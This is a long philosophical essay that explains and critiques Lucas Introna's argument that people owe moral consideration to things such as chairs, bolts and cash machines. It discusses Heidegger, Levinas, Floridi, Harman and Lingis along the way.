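# Lucas Introna on the ethics of things

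## Introna's question and the philosophy behind it

Lucas Introna, born in 1961, is Professor of Organisation, Technology and Ethics at Lancaster University Management School in England. He began by studying how managers use information and has since written mostly on the ethics and politics of technology. In part of this work, from two working papers in 2003 to a book chapter in 2021, he asks whether human beings owe anything to things such as a chair, a bolt or a computer for their own sake, regardless of whether those things can feel or are useful to anyone.

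Introna thinks most people are too quick to say that we cannot wrong a thing directly, and that someone who smashes a neighbour's window wrongs only the neighbour. His distinction between "things" and "objects" shows where he thinks this answer goes wrong. He calls a non-human entity a "thing" when it is considered apart from its use to us, and an "object" when it counts only for its use. A paper cup can be either, depending on how the person holding it regards it.

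### Two senses of "ethics of machines"

The phrase "ethics of machines" has two meanings, which Introna (2003), in *The 'measure of a man' and the ethics of machines*, takes care to separate. (By "machine" he means, very broadly, any self-contained device that lets people do something they could not do without it.)

In the first sense, the phrase refers to the values and interests that designers build into machines. The political theorist Langdon Winner made this idea well known in a 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", and Introna's recurring example of it is the cash machine. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology*, he says the design assumes a customer who can see the screen, read it, remember a code and key it in. Someone who is blind, uses a wheelchair or has trouble remembering numbers may be unable to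 get at their own money. Designers need not intend this, since they mostly think they are solving a technical problem and work from their own idea of a normal customer. In the 2003 paper, Introna adds that if the spread of cash machines leads banks to close branches, the people who cannot use the machines lose counter service as well.

In the second sense, the phrase refers to the weight of our moral responsibility towards machines themselves. For the cash machine, the question is then whether the bank, the engineers or the customers owe it anything, whereas the first sense concerns the customers it shuts out.

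Introna considers the first inquiry important and badly neglected, and he has done a good deal of it, including studies with colleagues of search engines and facial recognition. In *Maintaining the reversibility of foldings*, Introna (2007) called the usual picture of technology, as a technical means to ends that society sets, inadequate and even dangerous. Here he asks the second question, which is logically independent of the first. One could hold that every machine carries a politics and also that no machine deserves moral consideration, which means being taken into account for its own sake. Winner's thesis requires only that the victims be human. Researchers could uncover any number of biased cash machines without showing that anyone has moral obligations to a cash machine, so Introna needs a further argument.

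### Scripts and hybrids

He nevertheless starts from the first inquiry, because it supplies one of his premises. This premise comes from actor-network theory, a school in the sociology of science and technology whose leading figures include Bruno Latour, Michel Callon, Madeleine Akrich and John Law. They count things as well as people among the participants in social life. They use "script" to mean a course of action that designers build into an artefact and that draws its users into following it. For example, users of a cash machine must insert a card, enter a code and choose an amount, in that order.

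Introna (2003), in *On the Ethics of (Object) Things*, describes how people negotiate over values and interests and then inscribe the outcome in the material of doors, locks and chairs, which makes it more or less permanent. It is often less permanent because things break and get lost, and users ignore a script or deliberately misread it. In Latour's view, artefacts also change what people do in ways that nobody planned, rather than simply carrying out the designer's will. Still, improvising gets harder as an artefact becomes part of a larger system. For example, a customer who cannot work the cash machine can go into the branch instead, but only until the branch closes.

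If things shape people this thoroughly, and people make things for their own purposes, it is hard to say where one stops and the other starts. Latour, in The Serving Library's *How to do words with things*, writes that nobody has ever observed a human society that things did not build, and that things in turn are "full of people". Introna, for example, doubts whether a soldier stripped of satellite positioning, night vision and mobile communications is still a soldier. On this view, people have been human-technology hybrids since the first tools.

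The example shows only that a role depends on its equipment. A soldier on leave, without any kit, is still somebody who can be hurt, and wearing night-vision goggles doesn't change that. The example does support the weaker claim that in the daily running of an army or a bank, it is difficult to separate what the people do from what the equipment does. That claim is plausible, and much of Introna's later reasoning can be based on it.

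Introna calls the first inquiry the "ethics of monsters", borrowing Law's name for such hybrids. It includes practical questions, such as whether to buy designer goods made by children, or whether sellers should label tobacco and fairly traded food so that buyers know what they are taking part in. It also has limits, because in a complicated enough system even the experts cannot read the scripts. He mentions BSE, the cattle disease that reached people through beef. He is also disappointed that actor-network theorists trace in detail how values get into locks and keys but decline to judge the result because, they say, their method is descriptive. In his view no description is neutral. He thinks we should ask both whether a nuclear power station is safe and whether its builders are the sort of humans we want to be. The second question already points beyond the ethics of monsters, though it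 is still about us.

### Enframing and standing reserve

Introna uses phenomenology to move from what things do to us to how we regard them. Phenomenology is the philosophical tradition that studies what has to be in place for anything to appear to us as the thing it is. Introna gives the example of music. A tape recorder registers sound waves, but a person hears a song, or a car braking, and rarely a stream of frequencies, because the listener already has a sense of what music and cars are. Nobody notices this background understanding because it is so familiar.

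Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) asked what background modern people bring to the world as a whole. His answer, in the essay "The Question Concerning Technology", was *Gestell* ("enframing"), an outlook in which everything appears as a resource to be ordered. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Introna explains it as a mood, like the mood of a meeting, which everyone in the room shares but nobody decided on.

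Heidegger's own example is a river. The builder of an old wooden bridge lets the river run its course, while the builder of a hydroelectric plant turns it into a reservoir. The river becomes what Heidegger calls "standing reserve", stock kept ready for use. He is concerned with the outlook behind the plant rather than the environmental damage that dams do. No engineer would have proposed the plant unless the river had already looked like a supply of energy. When Heidegger says that the essence of technology is "nothing technological", he means that this outlook comes first and that particular machines make sense only within it.

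The American philosopher Albert Borgmann applied the idea to household devices. A household once had to chop wood, lay a fire and keep it going. With a thermostat, warmth is simply available, and the household no longer sees the work and fuel behind it. Introna accepts that the burden of everyday life might be too much without such devices, but he worries that people who expect the world to be available in this way will come to expect it of one another. In both 2003 papers he says that humans too end up as standing reserve, and his case against human-centred ethics depends on this move from things to people.

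Andrew Feenberg, another philosopher of technology, disputes Heidegger's diagnosis on the basis of ordinary experience. He argues that people have close relationships with particular artefacts that nobody could honestly describe as managing stock. Introna reports the objection without answering it. He seems, though, to hold a milder version of the thesis than the one Feenberg attacks, because he says, when discussing Borgmann, that the prevailing mood does not determine how we relate to what we meet. The milder version allows that people can treat rivers as stock and their friends as friends, so Introna has to show that indifference to things spreads to persons. But he could hardly want the strong version to be true, since under total enframing nobody could treat things in any other way, and there would be no point in asking them to.

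### Levinas's Other

Heidegger offers a diagnosis but, as Introna reads him, only hints at an ethics, so Introna turns to Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995), a Lithuanian-born French philosopher. Levinas begins with one person facing another. He thought that moral philosophy usually begins in the wrong place, by settling on a principle, or on a property such as sentience or reason, and then seeing which cases fall under it.

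When a stranger stands in front of me, I can sort them by nationality, gender or occupation. Each label may be accurate, but together they miss that this is a particular person and no other. Levinas calls the one who exceeds all my categories the Other. The capital letter marks his use of the French *autrui*, which Introna glosses as a radically singular Other, rather than *autre*, the ordinary word for "other". He calls the encounter with the Other "the face", meaning the way the stranger's presence interrupts my habit of treating the world as arranged around me, rather than the physical face. I am already under a demand to respond before I consider which rule applies, and walking past is one way of responding. Nobody else can respond in my place, and Levinas calls the responsibility infinite because I have never done enough. Introna therefore describes ethics as "being arrested by our infinite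 responsibility toward the Other facing us".

Debates about moral status, the standing that entitles an entity to moral consideration, are normally about whether the entity has the right property, which someone could in principle find out by examining it. If Levinas is right, responsibility comes before any such examination. This helps Introna, who wants to discuss things that would fail every test of this kind. It is also a weakness, because if responsibility precedes every criterion, there is no way to tell when someone has merely imagined it.

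A further difficulty, which Introna acknowledges, is that Levinas was writing about human beings. In the paper on machines, Introna calls Levinas's work "essentially anthropocentric" and proposes a more radical reading of it. In a footnote to the other paper, he admits that in applying Levinas to things, "we might be speaking for him here". Introna can therefore cite Levinas for the account of how one person is responsible to another, but extending it to chairs and bolts is Introna's own step. He later draws support for that step from the philosopher Silvia Benso, whose book *The Face of Things* came out in 2000.

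### The texts, from 2003 to 2021

The two working papers have consecutive numbers in Lancaster's series and share several passages almost word for word. *On the Ethics of (Object) Things* draws more on Heidegger and recommends "letting be", his term for an attentive way of dealing with things that does not force them into our purposes. It ends with advice, including that designers should make things as ends in themselves and not just as means. The paper on machines discusses a *Star Trek* episode in which a court decides whether an android is property, and relies more on Levinas and Jacques Derrida. Both papers call for a "decentred" ethics, with no privileged centre, human or biological, from which to rank everything else.

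Introna's main published statement came six years later in *Ethics and the speaking of things* (Introna 2009), an article in *Theory, Culture & Society*. It follows the first working paper in moving from hybrids to standing reserve to letting be, but adds two ideas that don't appear in the drafts. One is Graham Harman's tool-being, the reality of an object that withdraws from every use and description of it. The other is the community of those who have nothing in common, which comes from Alphonso Lingis, an American philosopher who also translated Levinas into English. Introna and Harman had been in direct contact by then. The introduction to Harman's *Prince of Networks* records that both gave presentations at a symposium on the book's manuscript at the London School of Economics on 5 February 2008, with Latour there to respond. The article also has a different aim from the working paper,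 as Introna now suspects that ethics itself is a form of the will to power and "very tentatively" proposes replacing it with an ethos, a way of living with things.

Introna returned to the android's trial the following year in *The 'measure of a man' and the ethos of hospitality* (Introna, 2010), published in the journal *AI & Society*. There he reworked the second draft, correcting "decentring" human-centred ethics to "overcoming" it and drawing on Derrida for his guiding idea, hospitality.

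Introna developed the theme in two book chapters before the last of the main texts. *Otherness and the letting-be of becoming* (2013) addressed scholars of organisation, and *Ethics and flesh* (2014) appeared in *Ruin Memories*, a collection on the archaeology of the recent past. Reviewing the collection, Geneviève Godbout (2015) noted that many of its contributors used letting be to criticise their discipline's human bias, though she found no agreed ethics across the 23 chapters. The appeal to archaeologists is understandable, because a disused factory no longer has a use, and anyone who still feels some obligation towards it must have another reason.

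The same is true of the bolt at the start of Introna's *Touching tactfully* (2021). He stepped on it in the road, put it in his pocket and later set it beside his keyboard, where over time he came to feel that it was somehow questioning him. The chapter appeared in another archaeological collection, *After Discourse*, which Routledge published just before the end of 2020. In it, ethics means being exposed to the reality of other beings before any talk of right and wrong. Introna looks for this exposure in touch, drawing on Lingis, Derrida and Jean-Luc Nancy. His question has hardly changed since 2003, but he offers less practical guidance. When he asks where his discussion leaves us in practice, he answers "Somewhere and nowhere", whereas the first working paper had instructions for designers.

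## Why Introna rejects human-centred ethics

Introna's advice to designers assumes that things have a moral claim on us. The usual view in Western ethics is that they do not, because human interests or human traits decide what counts morally. Introna argues against this human-centred view mainly in the two working papers of 2003. These papers mix several lines of thought, which are easier to judge as three separate arguments.

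### Disposable things and disposable people

The argument that Introna develops most fully concerns what happens to people who treat things as disposable. In *On the Ethics of (Object) Things*, Introna reasons roughly as follows:

1. People and things make each other what they are, and nobody can draw a firm boundary between them, in principle or in practice.
2. In human-centred ethics, things have only use value, so we may dump them once they stop being useful.
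3. People and things belong to the same networks, and without a firm boundary, the way we regard the things in a network becomes the way we regard the people in it.
4. So people, too, come to count only for their use.

Introna gives the example of a bank customer who has forgotten his PIN. The cash machine pays out nothing, and until the customer can give the number he is "of no significance". To get a new PIN, he has to prove his identity with a passport or a driving licence. Each step depends on a number or a document rather than on the person himself. Introna concludes that people become standing reserve in this way.

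Introna also uses this argument to answer the complaint that nobody should worry about chairs while there is so much human suffering. He thinks our indifference to beings that matter starts with the idea that some beings matter less, or not at all.

However, a blurred boundary can still mark a real difference, just as noon differs from midnight even though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night. In *The Public Thing*, the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh (2009) makes the related point that a society can be a mixture of people and things without each of its members being a mixture. A bank is a hybrid of clerks, customers and machines, but if a customer goes home without money, the customer is the only one of them who goes hungry as a result.

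The claim that things have only use value in human-centred ethics is also too quick. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, argues that we can owe respect to a flag, a rock or a lover's gift because of what it means to somebody, even if it has no value of its own. Introna would probably call this use in a wider sense. In the chapter on touch, Introna quotes William Morris's rule that a house should contain only what is useful or beautiful, and says that both kinds of thing serve our purposes. But a thing that has only use value in this wider sense need not be disposable; few people, for example, treat a wedding ring that way.

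The biggest gap is in the step from things to people. Kant held that things have a price, whereas persons have dignity, a worth that no price can match. A Kantian can throw away the cup and protect the person who drank from it without any contradiction. The Kantian can even explain what is wrong in the PIN story, if anything is: the bank handled a person as a number. That would be a breach of human-centred ethics rather than an application of it. (The PIN is also there to keep other people away from the customer's savings, so it is an odd example of indifference to him.)

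Introna's best reply is that he is describing a tendency, not a logical consequence. People who live among disposable things may get used to disposing, whatever Kant says. This is possible, but it is an empirical claim that he supports only with examples. It also faces Feenberg's objection, which Introna reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that not all our everyday dealings with technology are enframing. If Feenberg is right, indifference to things may not be general enough to spread to people. Introna's own habits support Feenberg, since he keeps years of old glasses and broken watches in a desk drawer and says they seem to have some sort of hold on him.

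Even if the tendency is real, the disposability argument cannot show that we owe things anything, though it might change how we treat them. Introna himself describes the blurred boundary and the spread of indifference as "anthropocentric reasons" for giving up anthropocentric ethics, and he is right, since the harm is to people. A human-centred philosopher could accept both concerns and tell us to treat cups with more care for people's sake. Kant similarly thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it hardens us towards one another.

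### Who chooses the criteria

To show that things might count for their own sake, Introna has to challenge the tests that they fail. His argument is this:

1. Human-centred ethics needs a criterion for who counts, such as sentience, rationality or autonomy.
2. Human beings choose the criterion, and they choose traits that they already have.
3. A criterion that the judges chose because it suits them has no authority over those it excludes.
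4. So when a thing fails such a test, this does not show that it has no claim on us.

Introna asks us to imagine a world in which androids are the majority and decide that the ultimate measure of moral significance, besides sentience, is having a reusable body. Humans would fail this test, and androids might find that as natural as we find ranking humans above dogs and dogs above stones. Introna says he would object to our ranking if he were a stone and could speak in human terms. He thinks we notice non-humans only when ignoring them hurts us, as when we began to care about the ozone layer because its loss would damage our skin.

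The android example shows that a majority cannot make a trait morally important by voting for it. But we presumably think the androids are wrong because a human they mistreat still suffers, whether or not that human's body is reusable, and this reason appeals to a better criterion. Who picks a criterion does not determine whether it is right, just as a judge who owns a house may still be correct that burglary is wrong. Pain matters to whoever feels it, whether or not a judge approves. Pain is also a strange criterion for a species that only wants to favour itself, since taking animal pain seriously makes meat more expensive and some medical research harder.

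Introna's question still has some force, though. A dog's ability to suffer is enough to earn it moral consideration, but this does not show that a stone, which cannot suffer, deserves none. Anyone who wants to exclude the stone must also assume that only sentience, or some similar trait, could give it a claim. Introna can fairly ask for a defence of that assumption, but the lack of one would not prove that the stone counts.

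Introna discusses two philosophers who tried to find a wider criterion. One of them, the environmental ethicist Paul Taylor, proposed in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that an entity is morally significant if it has "a good of its own" and its flourishing would be a good thing. A tree qualifies, although it feels nothing. Introna asks who will judge what is good when one entity's good competes with another's.

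Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, thought Taylor should have extended moral consideration further. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, he points out that a company or a political party can pass Taylor's test, while the giant Buddha statues near Bamiyan fail it. He replaces benefit and harm, which suit living things, with enhancement and damage, so that everything that exists passes.

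According to Floridi, we can describe each of these entities as an "information object", a bundle of attributes with rules for how it behaves. (He takes the term from programming and does not mean "object" in Introna's sense.) His example is a chess pawn. If the piece goes missing, a cork can replace it, because its colour, position and possible moves make it a pawn.

Floridi's argument that information objects have value starts with Mary, who has been irreversibly brain-dead since birth. Kant's account makes dignity depend on rational freedom, which Mary never had and never will have. Yet few people would say that a surgeon may take her organs at will. Floridi infers that she deserves respect for something more basic, such as being a living organism. Even after she dies, her corpse deserves some respect, as Apollo insists in the *Iliad* when Achilles abuses Hector's body. The only remaining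 basis for that respect is that the corpse is an information object. Floridi concludes that being an information object is enough for a minimal claim to respect, which more important considerations can override. This last step is doubtful because, on Brey's approach, Achilles could owe the respect to Hector's father rather than to the corpse.

Introna also questions why Floridi chose information. He suggests that we may already value it, or that we may see order in it and prefer order to chaos. This suggestion has some merit, since Floridi's basic moral laws are directed against "entropy", his word for the destruction and depletion of information objects. But the charge of favouritism does not fit Floridi well, because a chair meets his criterion as easily as a person does. In *Information Ethics*, a set of replies to his critics, Floridi (2008) also says that he adopts the informational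 description because it suits an inclusive ethics, and denies that it is the only correct one.

Adam (2008) defends Floridi in *Ethics for things*, drawing on actor-network theory, Daniel Dennett's idea that we can treat a system as if it had intentions, and what Lorenzo Magnani calls "moral mediators" (roughly, things through which people act morally). Her use of actor-network theory is awkward for Introna because it means that someone can start from his premises about hybrids and reach Floridi's ethics instead of Levinas's. Still, such theories are better at showing what things do in moral life than at showing that we owe those things anything.

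Rafael Capurro, who like Introna works from Heidegger, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, Capurro (2008) holds that value arises when people evaluate things together. Things are worthless in themselves, and human beings, who do the evaluating, are "invaluable". If so, giving human beings a special place in ethics is not prejudice, because there is no value without someone to do the valuing. Floridi replies that evaluation may recognise value rather than create it, and asks readers whether they would still have value if nobody valued them. Surely they would. But a person whom nobody values still cares what happens to them, and a bolt does not, so Floridi's reply works for persons without showing that a bolt has value.

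### Beyond comparison

Introna's deeper objection to Taylor and Floridi would apply even to a perfectly unbiased criterion. He thinks that any common category for all things, however generous, already does them an injustice:

1. Each being is singular, like Levinas's Other, and there is always more to it than any category captures.
2. To rank two beings, we have to measure both by some category that they share.
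3. Measuring them in this way denies what is singular in each, and this is a kind of violence.
4. So every moral ranking wrongs the beings that we rank.

Introna concludes that all things are "equally worthy" of moral consideration from the start. Yet he denies that a person and a chair are equal, and jokes that he is not calling for a "Royal Society for the Protection of Chairs". He argues that calling them equal is also a comparison, and that it wrongs both just as much as ranking the person higher.

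Introna can logically hold both that neither a person nor a chair ranks higher in moral standing and that the two are not equal. These views would contradict each other only if any two things had to be either ranked or equal, and some orderings leave pairs unranked. Suppose we call one set "smaller" than another when the other contains all its members and more. The set containing only 1 and the set containing only 2 are then not equal, and neither is smaller.

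The word "equally" is harder to explain because it looks like a comparison. The most charitable reading is that Introna means we should exclude nothing from consideration in advance, even if some things matter more than others. Similarly, a hospital that sees everyone who comes in does not consider a cut finger as serious as a heart attack.

But the hospital then ranks its patients, and Introna's position makes ranking difficult. In a house fire, nearly everyone would save the child rather than the chair, and would be appalled by someone who hesitated. Introna allows such choices. He says that we must "compare the incomparable" every day, and that we should go on calculating, though with fear and trembling. If everyone has to compare, however, it is unclear why comparing should count against human-centred ethics in particular. Introna also needs to compare wrongs. Sorting bolts by size and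 sorting people by race both put singular beings into categories, and unless he can say that sorting people by race is far worse, "violence" is not a very useful word for either.

Introna may mainly be criticising an attitude. Someone who considers the chair and then leaves it behind differs from someone who leaves it behind and says afterwards that "it was just a thing after all", an excuse that he thinks has made ethics too easy. Whether this difference can guide choices depends on what letting things be requires.

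Brey objected that, on Floridi's theory, a human being seems to be worth no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi replied that all things can have value without having equal value, just as all physical things have a size without being the same size. In his theory, everything has some minimal value, while respect for human dignity is absolute. Introna cannot give this answer because he refuses to rank things by value, so he also gives up the simplest explanation of why the child comes first.

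### Human dignity without a dividing line

Introna denies that he is extending moral concern from animals to things such as chairs. He contrasts his question with that of Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, whom he takes to be asking what ethics becomes when we add the non-human to our "ethical calculus". Adding the non-human in this way leaves the existing ethics in place and applies it more widely. Introna had already said in 2003 that we should not extend moral consideration to things, because we should never have assumed that it had limits.

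This is mainly a dispute about who has to give reasons. Anyone who extends ethics to things has to justify including them, whereas Introna asks why we excluded them in the first place. Floridi keeps a calculus but shifts the burden in a similar way, by treating everything as worthy of respect until someone shows otherwise. Brey demands good reasons before we start valuing new things. Floridi replies that we need such reasons before we start hating something, but not before we start loving it. However, if respect for things is to make any practical difference, it will sometimes take people's time or money, and they can reasonably ask why they should give it.

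Coeckelbergh raises a more serious problem. He is criticising Latour and does not mention Introna, but his warning applies to anyone who gives up the division between humans and non-humans. He argues that we can say human beings as such have rights only if we keep that division strict. Without it, we could still care about suffering, but we could not object to cruelty on the ground that the victim is human. He compares this loss to the death of God as the existentialists understood it, in that people who no longer hold the belief should face the consequences and not carry on as before. He thinks we should give up the division only if we gain a better understanding of what we want to do together with things.

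Introna could answer that, on his reading of Levinas, responsibility comes before any division between human and non-human. He could also point to how people have used the division. Coeckelbergh himself notes that they have treated women, as well as animals, as non-human and as slaves. But the campaigners against slavery, whose motto was "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", kept the division and insisted that the slave was on the human side of it.

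Rights also protect people by ruling out some trades. A hospital may scrap an old scanner to pay for a new roof, but it may not sacrifice a patient for one. Kant, like Introna, said that the worth of persons is beyond comparison, but this protected persons because he thought everything else could be traded. If the scanner, the roof and the patient are all beyond comparison, then either the hospital may trade none of them, and cannot run, or it may trade any of them, and the patient is no longer safe. Introna surely wants to protect the patient, but he needs a reason that does not depend on ranking her above the scanner.

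## How a thing can be an other, and what letting it be requires

Besides his case against human-centred ethics, Introna needs a reason to think that we owe things anything. He builds one from Levinas, Heidegger, Harman and Lingis, who disagree with one another on points that matter to him. The core of it is this:

1. Whatever exceeds all my categories, as Levinas's Other does, puts me under a demand to respond.
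2. Things exceed all my categories and uses, as Heidegger and Harman hold in different ways.
3. So things put me under a demand to respond.
4. The right response to something that exceeds my categories is to let it be, rather than force it into them.

Lingis helps to explain how anyone could respond to something with which they have nothing in common.

### From persons to things

Levinas would probably have rejected the first premise in this general form, since he was thinking of other people. Cook (2022) wants to reopen the question of who counts as an Other, but acknowledges that the overwhelming majority of commentators think it must be a human being. Hand (2021), in *Being for every other*, traces Levinas's influence on environmental writers and finds that some fundamentally distort his thought. Introna can depart from Levinas, but he needs a reason to think that things also have whatever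 makes a stranger's presence demanding.

A thing does not make an ethical demand on me just because it is more than I can grasp. Nobody will ever know all the digits of pi, for example, but that doesn't give us obligations to pi. A stranger also exceeds my categories, but a stranger can be hungry or afraid of me too, and it is hard to say how much of the demand would remain without that. Introna seems to recognize the difficulty, because in 2003 he pairs the face of the destitute with "the fragility of the thing". A cup is fragile, but he still has to show either that breaking is bad for the cup or that the demand doesn't depend on whether it is.

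Benso had already pointed out in *The Face of Things* that Levinas's ethics leaves out things and that Heidegger's account of things lacks an ethics, which is the gap Introna wants to fill. She thinks things have a more fragile otherness than persons do, and that we meet it in touch and tenderness. This is more cautious than Introna's view that things are Others "equally deserving of moral consideration". If a chair has a weaker kind of moral claim than a child, Benso can also simply say that we should save the child from a house fire first, an answer Introna gave up.

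### The jug and the pen

Heidegger eventually found a way to describe things that does not start from what we want from them. In *Being and Time* (1927), a thing has its meaning within a web of references, which he calls a world. Introna explains this with a pen. It refers to paper, the paper to a desk and the desk to a study, and the pen also refers to somebody who might read what one writes. Without these references, the pen would be only a piece of plastic with ink in it. At this stage, the references still depend on human purposes.

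In the later essay "The Thing", Heidegger tries to describe a world that does not depend on human purposes in this way. His example is a jug. He says that the potter had to make the jug because it is this holding vessel, which reverses the usual view that it holds wine because a potter made it to do so. The wine poured from it comes from soil and sunshine. People, who will one day die, drink it and may offer some to the gods. Heidegger calls these four earth, sky, mortals and divinities, together "the fourfold", and says that the jug gathers them.

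Introna's own examples are easier to recognise. They include a worn chair at a window, a labourer's dirty shoes by the door and fading gravestones. When someone clears out a dead parent's house, a chair can bring back the parent's whole life in a way that its measurements cannot. But that life is a human one, and the chair moves us because somebody used to sit in it. Introna's example of a perfectly round pebble on a beach suits his purpose better because nobody made or used the pebble, but it is less clear what world it gathers.

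### Harman's withdrawn objects

For Harman, things have a reality that does not depend on anyone's life. He also starts from *Being and Time*, where a carpenter hardly notices a hammer until it breaks. Harman infers that the hammer must always have been more than the carpenter's use of it and more than a scientific description could fully capture, and he calls this surplus its tool-being.

Harman (2019) argues in *Editorial Introduction for the Topical Issue "Object-Oriented Ontology and Its Critics"* that Heidegger and Kant wrongly treated this limit as one that only human beings face. He thinks that even when one object acts on another, neither brings out the other's full reality. For example, fire burns cotton without interacting with its colour or smell. He now prefers the word "withholding" to "withdrawal", because an object does not first show itself and then retreat.

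C. J. Davies, one of the critics in that issue, replies that Harman's arguments prove at most the truism that not all of a thing's properties matter when it interacts with something else. Harman disagrees, but the truism may be all that Introna can safely use. It makes his second premise true but not very interesting. Most people would accept that the cup in my hand has properties I am not using, and still throw the cup away.

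It is also doubtful whether Introna can combine Harman with Heidegger. In *Aesthetics as First Philosophy*, an essay on Levinas in Naked Punch, Harman writes that there is "no greater Imperialism than the philosophy of mutually determining things". Heidegger's account of the pen looks like such a philosophy, and so does Introna's own premise that people and things make each other what they are. If a pen is nothing but its references to paper, desks and readers, it has no further reality that could remain hidden.

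Introna can keep a modest version of both ideas. Relations may determine what a thing means to us without determining everything it is. A pen counts as a pen because people write, but its plastic would melt at the same temperature if they stopped. Heidegger says that showing a thing in one way conceals it in others, so he and Harman can agree that no set of dealings with a thing exhausts it. But Introna has to give up the idea that things and people are made what they are entirely by relations.

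Harman admires Levinas for describing a contact in which I take something seriously without merging with it. But he complains that Levinas assumes only human beings are capable of this contact, and treats rocks and animals only as links in a causal chain. In the later *Call to Action*, Harman adds that Levinas was less interesting on otherness than on the immediate enjoyment of the senses.

So far Introna could agree, at least about rocks. But Harman also complains in the Naked Punch essay that Levinas turns the Other into a formless "One", and this counts against Introna. Harman says that rocks, chairs and trees are not infinitely other, because what each can and cannot do is quite definite. Introna comes close to the formless "One" in 2021, when he says that the discarded bolt affected him as no particular thing, and that "it being a bolt is irrelevant". If so, a spoon would have affected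 him just as well, which is hard to reconcile with a defence of singular things. Harman also concludes that ethics cannot be first philosophy, and gives that place to aesthetics. He does not infer from his theory that we have duties to objects.

### A community of the dying

Lingis distinguishes two ways of belonging together. In what he calls the rational community, people speak as representatives. When a chemist reports a result, it matters what she says but not who she is, since any competent chemist could have reported it. At a deathbed this kind of speech fails. There is nothing useful to say, though it matters that one says something, and in the end one reaches for the dying person's hand. Lingis calls those who meet this way the community of those who have nothing in common. He thinks it accompanies the rational community like a shadow, so nobody has to choose between them.

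Introna sees a rational community of things in mass production, where items are interchangeable and broken ones are thrown away. He then extends the other community to things because they, too, are finite. Trees wither, bolts corrode and the universe cools, so we are all "dying together". He takes from the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy the idea that a community does not need a shared identity, and that attempts to give it one have often led to violence.

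Finitude is something in common, but Introna could drop the word "nothing" and lose little. The comparison between rust and death is a bigger problem. We sit with the dying because something terrible is happening to them, whereas a corroding bolt doesn't lose anything it cared about. Lingis denies that holding a dying person's hand brings relief or hope, and he may be right that we would hold it anyway, but we do it for the sake of someone who is still there.

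Lingis has another idea that suits things better. In an interview in *Itinerant Philosophy* (George and Sparrow 2014), he objects to Heidegger's view that we are always looking for implements, obstacles and paths. When we step outside, he says, the glitter on a lake or the shifting shadows on a face captivate us for no further purpose. This is surely true, and it shows that people can attend to things without wanting to use them. But Lingis is describing delight, and Introna has already said that beautiful things serve our purposes just as useful ones do. Introna would need to explain why delight in a lake is a response to the lake's claim and not another thing we get out of it.

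### Neither mastery nor neglect

Heidegger's "letting be" is more active than leaving a thing alone. *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"* (Plunkett, 2021) discusses another of his bridges, a footbridge over a stream. The bridge changes the place, since people now cross the stream and its banks become two sides that face each other. People use the stream without treating it as only a resource or trying to control it completely. Similarly, someone who lets a violin be would keep it in tune and play it. Leaving it to crack in the attic would be neglect, and using it as a doorstop would be a small case of mastery.

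The attitude also takes work. *Letting things Be for themselves. Gelassenheit as enabling thinking* (2018) describes it as an intellectual independence from technology that people reach through a particular kind of thinking. Introna calls it an "active and ongoing passivity" and recommends a practice of mindfulness. He is more hopeful than Heidegger, who thought people could not will themselves into a new outlook and would have to receive it. Plunkett thinks Heidegger seriously underestimated what people can change, and Introna's advice makes sense only if Plunkett is right.

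In 2003 Introna developed letting be in two directions. The first, which he calls "things as poets", is to notice what things reveal about us. Landfills show that our projects come to an end, as we do. Cathedrals and office towers show how much we want to outlast our deaths. Before throwing away a polystyrene cup, a mindful person might ask what using it reveals about how they regard others, including the cup. These are good questions, but most are about the person holding the cup, so someone could learn all of this and still believe that discarding a thing does not wrong it.

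The other direction, "the poetry of things", is to avoid reducing things to devices. Introna's model is a skilled artisan with her tools. She knows them individually, speaks of them tenderly, maintains them carefully and may be distressed to lose one. He contrasts this with plastic cups and pens, which manufacturers design for disposal. Nobody decorates such a cup, and he sees decoration as a way of honouring a thing. He therefore asks designers to think through the relationships their products make possible and what those products hide.

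The artisan example supports Introna's view that use and respect are compatible, since she came to respect her chisel by using it. He also mentions a writer and her computer, so his view is not limited to traditional crafts. But the artisan uses her chisel to cut wood. If the oak is a singular Other too, her care for one thing consists partly in cutting up another, and Introna does not explain why this is acceptable. We could say that a fine table justifies cutting up a plank, but then we would be ranking things again.

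### Contact and tact

By 2021 Introna was writing about touch rather than design. He sometimes picked up the bolt on his desk to feel its contours and the coolness of the steel. It seemed to him a mirror, in which he saw himself as someone who picks things up in the street and as a member of a species that arranges the world for its own purposes. He describes the call of things as a faint murmur that is easy to miss in a busy life.

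Touch interests Introna because it exposes the person who touches. I can see a bolt from across the room, but to touch it I have to be there, and it presses back on my finger. I also discover where I stop, since I can reach the surface of another body but not get past it.

Introna distinguishes two sides of touch. In touch as contact, we try to find out what something is like. We register whether a surface is hard or cold and fit the answer into a body of knowledge. His extreme case is the Large Hadron Collider, and he adds that scientists try to keep themselves out of the result. In touch as tact, we hold back at the moment of contact because we acknowledge something in the other that no touch can reach. The idea comes from Derrida, whose "law of tact" means knowing how to touch without touching too much. We can also look and listen tactfully.

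The distinction is familiar from ordinary life, where a doctor can examine a patient's arm correctly and still make the patient feel like a specimen. But Introna also says that tact is "utterly indifferent to differences" and seeks not to be informed. This cannot be right about tact as we know it, because a tactful doctor notices where the arm hurts. Introna himself had to study the bolt before it came to trouble him. Tact seems to be a way of using what we learn through contact, and it would be clumsy without that knowledge.

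Introna also suggests that we call some things untouchable to protect ourselves from what touching them might reveal. He mentions the Hindu caste system and the waste sites at the edges of cities in the same sentence. The suggestion is perceptive about caste, because the person treated as dirt was never dirt, and contact might force people to see the injustice. To say the same of a waste site, Introna would already have to know that calling it waste does it an injustice.

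### Whether the bolt calls

The obvious objection is that bolts don't call anyone and Introna imagined the call. He is careful to say that the bolt "seemed" to question him. He was probably questioning himself, prompted by the bolt.

Introna could reply that the call was never a message. On this view, even walking past the bolt is a response, as it is with Levinas's stranger, so I cannot avoid the question of how to treat it. This is true in a sense, but I also must either step on a particular paving stone or not, and it does not follow that I owe the stone an answer.

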